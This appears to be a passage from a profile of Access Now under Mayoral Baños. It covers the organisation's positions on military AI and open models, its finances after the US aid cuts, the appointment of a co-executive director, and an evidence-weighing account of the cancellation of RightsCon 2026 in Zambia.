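Nine days before the second brief, Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals had made stronger demands in Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. They called on companies to stop supplying AI for the kill chain and on states to stop using it to select targets. They also want companies to withhold AI that supports other military decisions until meaningful human control and accountability are possible. They do not consider it a sufficient safeguard at present to have a "human in the loop" who must approve the system's recommendation, because that person may simply approve whatever appears on the screen.

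The signatories blame AI for making US strikes on Iran faster and more destructive, though they concede that its precise role remains unclear. That concession weakens their account of the war more than their demand for transparency. They want a halt only to military uses of AI, so companies could go on training more capable models for other purposes.

Access Now signed as an organisation and Solomon as an individual. Mayoral Baños is not among the individual signatories, but this means little because his organisation is first on the list. In Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Marwa Fatafta, its policy director for the Middle East and North Africa, called AI "the new gunpowder" and technology companies the new arms dealers.

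#### Openness

Access Now also wants more people to be able to build and adapt AI themselves. Franco Giandana Gigena, a policy analyst, delivered its *Oral Statement* (2026) at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on 7 July. He argued that developers should share models with "meaningful openness" and necessary safeguards, so that countries of the Global Majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live) could build their own technical capacity and depend less on foreign expertise. He said that people need agency as well as access. Access Now's post *Openness in AI development*, published on 21 October, discusses initiatives that use openness to give people more agency over AI and to advance technology in the public interest.

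The distinction between access and agency resembles the reasoning behind the IFA's ownership of its app.

Access Now's other campaigns make one risk of openness obvious. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, a police force or army can download it too, and the developer cannot easily take it back. Openness can also conflict with Indigenous data sovereignty, because a developer could openly release a model trained on a community's language or teachings without that community's consent. The "necessary safeguards" Giandana Gigena mentioned could include rules against both, but he did not specify any.

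## Leading Access Now through funding cuts, shared leadership and the loss of RightsCon 2026

Mayoral Baños had run Access Now for less than four months when the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025. The government then began to dissolve its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for digital security help desks, independent journalism and efforts to keep the internet on during elections.

Digital rights groups felt the effects almost at once. *100 Days of Trump* (Jahangir, 2025) reported a survey in which 71 per cent of such organisations in Global Majority countries had already scaled back their programmes. Nearly 35 per cent of the affected groups in Africa had laid off staff. Freedom House, a large American organisation, also lost a grant that covered half the annual budget of *Freedom on the Net*, its global assessment of internet freedom.

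### How exposed Access Now was

Access Now wrote in *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* that it had never received US government money for its programmes. It did depend on other governments, whose grants made up two-thirds of its income in 2023 and half in 2024, according to its *Combined Financial Statements* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total income | $15.6m | $16.8m |
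| Government grants | $10.4m | $8.3m |
| Total spending | $18.5m | $15.8m |
| Staff costs | $9.1m | $9.2m |
| Event costs | $2.5m | $0.2m |
| Cash at year end | $7.3m | $4.9m |
| Net assets free of donor restrictions | $4.9m | $3.7m |

The US cuts therefore threatened Access Now indirectly. Groups that had lost American grants would ask the remaining funders for money, and people whose help desks had closed would be more likely to call Access Now's Helpline. Britain, the Netherlands and France also announced aid cuts, partly to pay for defence, and several foundations moved money from human rights to emergency relief.

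Access Now had only small reserves to absorb this. It recorded a $1.0 million surplus in 2024, but that came from grants tied to particular purposes or later years. The money it could spend freely shrank by $1.2 million, and the remainder would have covered just under three months of spending. Spending fell that year, mostly on events, because RightsCon met in Costa Rica in 2023 and not again until February 2025.

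Mayoral Baños led Access Now for only the last three months of 2024, so these figures reflect the finances he inherited more than his management. They also end before the aid freeze. Access Now does not appear to have announced any layoffs since, but only its 2025 accounts could show how much income it lost.

### Taipei and a second executive director

His first RightsCon as head of the organisation took place in Taipei in February 2025, with the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese non-profit, as local partner. No attendance figure or record of what he said there is readily available. Access Now had prepared for possible Chinese surveillance of the summit, Arzu Geybulla later told WIRED (2026), but it had never documented significant or overt Chinese pressure on RightsCon.

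Geybulla joined him as co-executive director in January 2026. She is an Azerbaijani journalist who has written for Al Jazeera and CNN International, edited South Caucasus and Turkey coverage at Global Voices and researched Azerbaijan for Human Rights Watch. In 2018 she launched Azerbaijan Internet Watch, which documents online censorship and surveillance there. In 2024 she co-founded the Free Voices Collective, an advocacy group of Azerbaijanis in exile.

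The board said it wanted the change to add leadership capacity, balance strategic and organisational work better, and strengthen programmes and fundraising. Access Now linked the decision to shrinking funds and rising authoritarianism, and reported that senior management fully supported it. Geybulla leads on "organizational impact", which includes strengthening the programmes. Access Now did not define Mayoral Baños's share in the same way. He presumably kept more of the running of the organisation, but this is a guess based on her remit.

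There is a reasonable case for two leaders at such a widely spread organisation, particularly when one of them has lived under the kind of repression it campaigns against. How Geybulla was appointed is easier to question. As a board member, she had overseen the job she now shares. Access Now had described a search in 2024 but did not mention one this time. Mayoral Baños welcomed her in a statement, saying Access Now was "fortifying itself" for a more difficult environment.

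### From endorsement to cancellation in Lusaka

RightsCon 2026 was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia, on 5 May. Access Now had promised in 2023 to bring the summit back to Africa. It first visited Zambia in 2024 and signed a public agreement with the Ministry of Technology and Science. It expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, from over 150 countries, for more than 500 sessions. RightsCon and the Zambian press have also given a figure of 5,000, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

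The fullest account of the following days is Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), which the whole team signed.

On Sunday 26 April the government endorsed the summit in a press release. The next day an official at the technology ministry called Nikki Gladstone, RightsCon's director, as she was about to fly to Zambia. By her account, he told her that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese civil society participants planned to attend. Access Now objected and warned the Taiwanese participants. The Open Culture Foundation confirmed to WIRED that it had received the warning. Soon afterwards, arriving participants reported that immigration officers had told them RightsCon was cancelled.

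On Tuesday 28 April, a public holiday, a senior ministry official called informally to say that the government would cancel or postpone the summit, but he could not explain who had decided this or why. He asked for the programme and the list of participants, and Access Now sent public information it had already supplied. At 9.33 that evening state media announced a postponement. Felix Mutati, the technology minister, attributed it to unfinished "administrative and security clearances" for some speakers and participants, and called the decision procedural (Lusaka Times, *Government postpones RightsCon 2026 Lusaka summit*, 2026).

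Mayoral Baños took part in the emergency group from Canada, where he was still preparing to fly out. Access Now had asked foreign embassies for help, and the first signs were good. He told Hendrix (2026), in *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia*, that the group had been reassuring partners that it was dealing with the rumours.

On Wednesday 29 April staff went to the ministry for an 11.30 meeting, which never took place, and delivered a letter by hand. The Ministry of Information and Media then issued its own statement, by its permanent secretary. The statement, *Zambia* (Kawana, 2026), gave a different reason from Mutati's, saying that the government now needed "comprehensive disclosure" about the summit's themes to make sure they fitted Zambia's national values and policy priorities. This was the turning point for Mayoral Baños, who concluded that ministries were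 coordinating without telling the organisers and that the government was not acting in good faith.

A few hours later the technology ministry sent its first official letter, over WhatsApp, with the same explanation. Access Now learned the actual terms informally, from several sources. To go ahead, it would have to moderate certain topics and exclude "communities at risk", including the Taiwanese, in person and online. Access Now refused and advised participants not to travel.

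On 30 April the news site News Diggers!, citing "well-placed sources", reported that the real cause was the presence of Taiwanese delegates who might criticise China in a venue China had paid for. Hendrix (2026) relayed the report in *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires 'Full Alignment' With 'National Values'*. Access Now published its full account on 1 May and blamed foreign interference.

Only about five Taiwanese had planned to attend, by the Open Culture Foundation's estimate in Focus Taiwan's *Excluding Taiwanese, moderating China content 'a red line'* (2026). Access Now gave up a gathering of thousands, but the conditions it refused also covered the content of sessions and other, unnamed communities. A human rights summit that lets one government remove participants by nationality would also have trouble refusing the next. Mayoral Baños called the demand "a clear red line". The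 reason for cancelling the online half is less clear, since Zambia was not running the platform, and Access Now did not explain it in its statement.

### How strong the evidence of Chinese pressure is

Access Now is the only source for what was said in the call on 27 April and for most of what is known about the informal conditions. It has not named the official or its other sources, citing the safety of those involved.

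An activist on the local organising committee told Human Rights Watch (2026) that China had expressed displeasure to the Zambian authorities about the Taiwanese guests. An employee of another human rights group told WIRED that one of its funders had described days of Chinese pressure. These accounts agree with each other and with News Diggers!, but all the sources are anonymous and some may have heard the story from the same people. Human Rights Watch could not verify that China had played a part.

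China had the means to pressure Zambia. It is Zambia's largest creditor, it helped pay for the conference centre, and a Chinese state-owned company signed a $1.5 billion power deal with Zambia on 23 April. Zambia might give in to a demand from Beijing because of these ties, but they don't show that Beijing made one.

The Chinese government does not seem to have responded publicly. Its embassy in Lusaka did not respond to Human Rights Watch or Focus Taiwan. *Advocacy group Access Now says major human rights conference was canceled* (Satter, 2026) reported that its Washington embassy did not immediately reply to Reuters. A week before the Lusaka decision, Taiwan had accused China of pressing three island states to close their airspace to Taiwan's president. China's foreign ministry praised the three states, according to WTOP, but that remark was about the flight, not RightsCon.

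Zambia came closest to confirming part of the story in late May, when Kawana told Heard (2026, *RightsCon*) that "diplomatic sensitivities" had emerged shortly before the event and played a role. He denied that external pressure drove Zambia's decisions and did not name a country.

Sishuwa Sishuwa, a Zambian historian, thinks the Chinese explanation is an excuse. He points out that parliament, next door to the venue, was considering some 70 bills, several of them repressive, and that a general election was due in August. He argues that the government did not want thousands of human rights activists watching. This explains the government's motive better than its timing, because it already knew about the election when it endorsed the summit on 26 April. It had also supported another digital rights conference in Zambia in 2025. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding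 Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision* treats Chinese pressure as the main trigger and domestic repression as a further cause, which fits the known facts best.

Access Now's two leaders described the cancellation with different degrees of certainty. Geybulla told WIRED that several pieces of information "indicated" Chinese interference, and that China was "apparently" trying to influence Zambia's treatment of the Taiwanese. Mayoral Baños called the cancellation a "calculated attempt to silence the global movement". Geybulla's wording fits the evidence better, because there is little evidence of what anyone intended.

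He and the team's statement also used the term "transnational repression", meaning action by a state to silence critics or groups outside its borders. The reported pressure, if it took place, would meet this broad definition. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) rejects the label because China had not threatened or blocked mainland dissidents or members of diasporas such as the Uyghurs, and prefers "malign foreign influence". Freedom House still regards the cancellation as an attack on activists who work across borders.

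### Whether Zambia was a poor choice

Human Rights Watch concluded that such events should be held in countries whose governments openly accept debate about human rights. Zambia enacted two cyber laws in April 2025, and the authorities have since used them to arrest political opponents. But Access Now chose Zambia in 2024, when the country's democracy looked healthier.

The rule is also difficult to apply. When Costa Rica hosted RightsCon in 2023, the authorities denied entry to more than 300 participants, most of them from the Global South. Gladstone told Hendrix that some possible hosts shut out people who need visas, while others are more open to outside pressure. Sulston, who had to cancel his own trip, agrees in *State interference and censorship at RightsCon 2026* (2026) that few countries combine respect for rights with a liberal visa policy, but concludes that the summit cannot rely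 on hosts over which China has strong influence.

Gladstone also said there had been no way to predict what happened. That is fair about the last-minute reversal, but the risk was foreseeable. Access Now was moving the summit straight from Taiwan to a country deeply in debt to China, and holding it in a building that China had helped pay for.

Mayoral Baños did not defend the choice of Zambia in detail. He said that Access Now could no longer consider only the local government and needed allies in other governments who would support a host under pressure with more than statements of concern. He also wanted the digital rights movement to learn from labour and land rights movements, and from Indigenous movements, which he knows from his own work.

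### The losses and the next summit

Mayoral Baños was in Lusaka by the end of the week when the summit should have taken place, meeting local groups and his own staff. Access Now was still closing contracts and invoices, and he gave no estimate of the cost. Bridget Andere, a senior policy analyst at Access Now, called the financial loss "significant" in an interview for *Censored in Lusaka* (Heard, 2026). Access Now spent $2.5 million on events in 2023, which gives a rough idea of the sums involved, although sponsors may have absorbed part of the loss. SMEX (2026) reported that participating groups already short of funds could not recover what they had spent on flights, visas and accommodation.

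Access Now asked its community what to do next and received about 1,400 replies. In the published results (RightsCon, 2026), 58 per cent said they would attend a rescheduled summit in 2026 if they could do so in person, and 13 per cent preferred to wait for 2027. Money was the most common main barrier to attending in person, named by 39 per cent.

Access Now chose a cheaper option, a 24-hour online summit supported by the Internet Society and Sweden's development agency. RightsCon (2026) announced it on 7 July and scheduled it for 22 and 23 September, with more than 50 sessions, about a tenth of the Lusaka programme. Participants could pay what they could afford or attend for free.

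*What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) had urged a member of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 states committed to digital rights, to offer a venue that people from the Global South could reach and afford. RightsCon did not name a host for 2027 in its July announcement.
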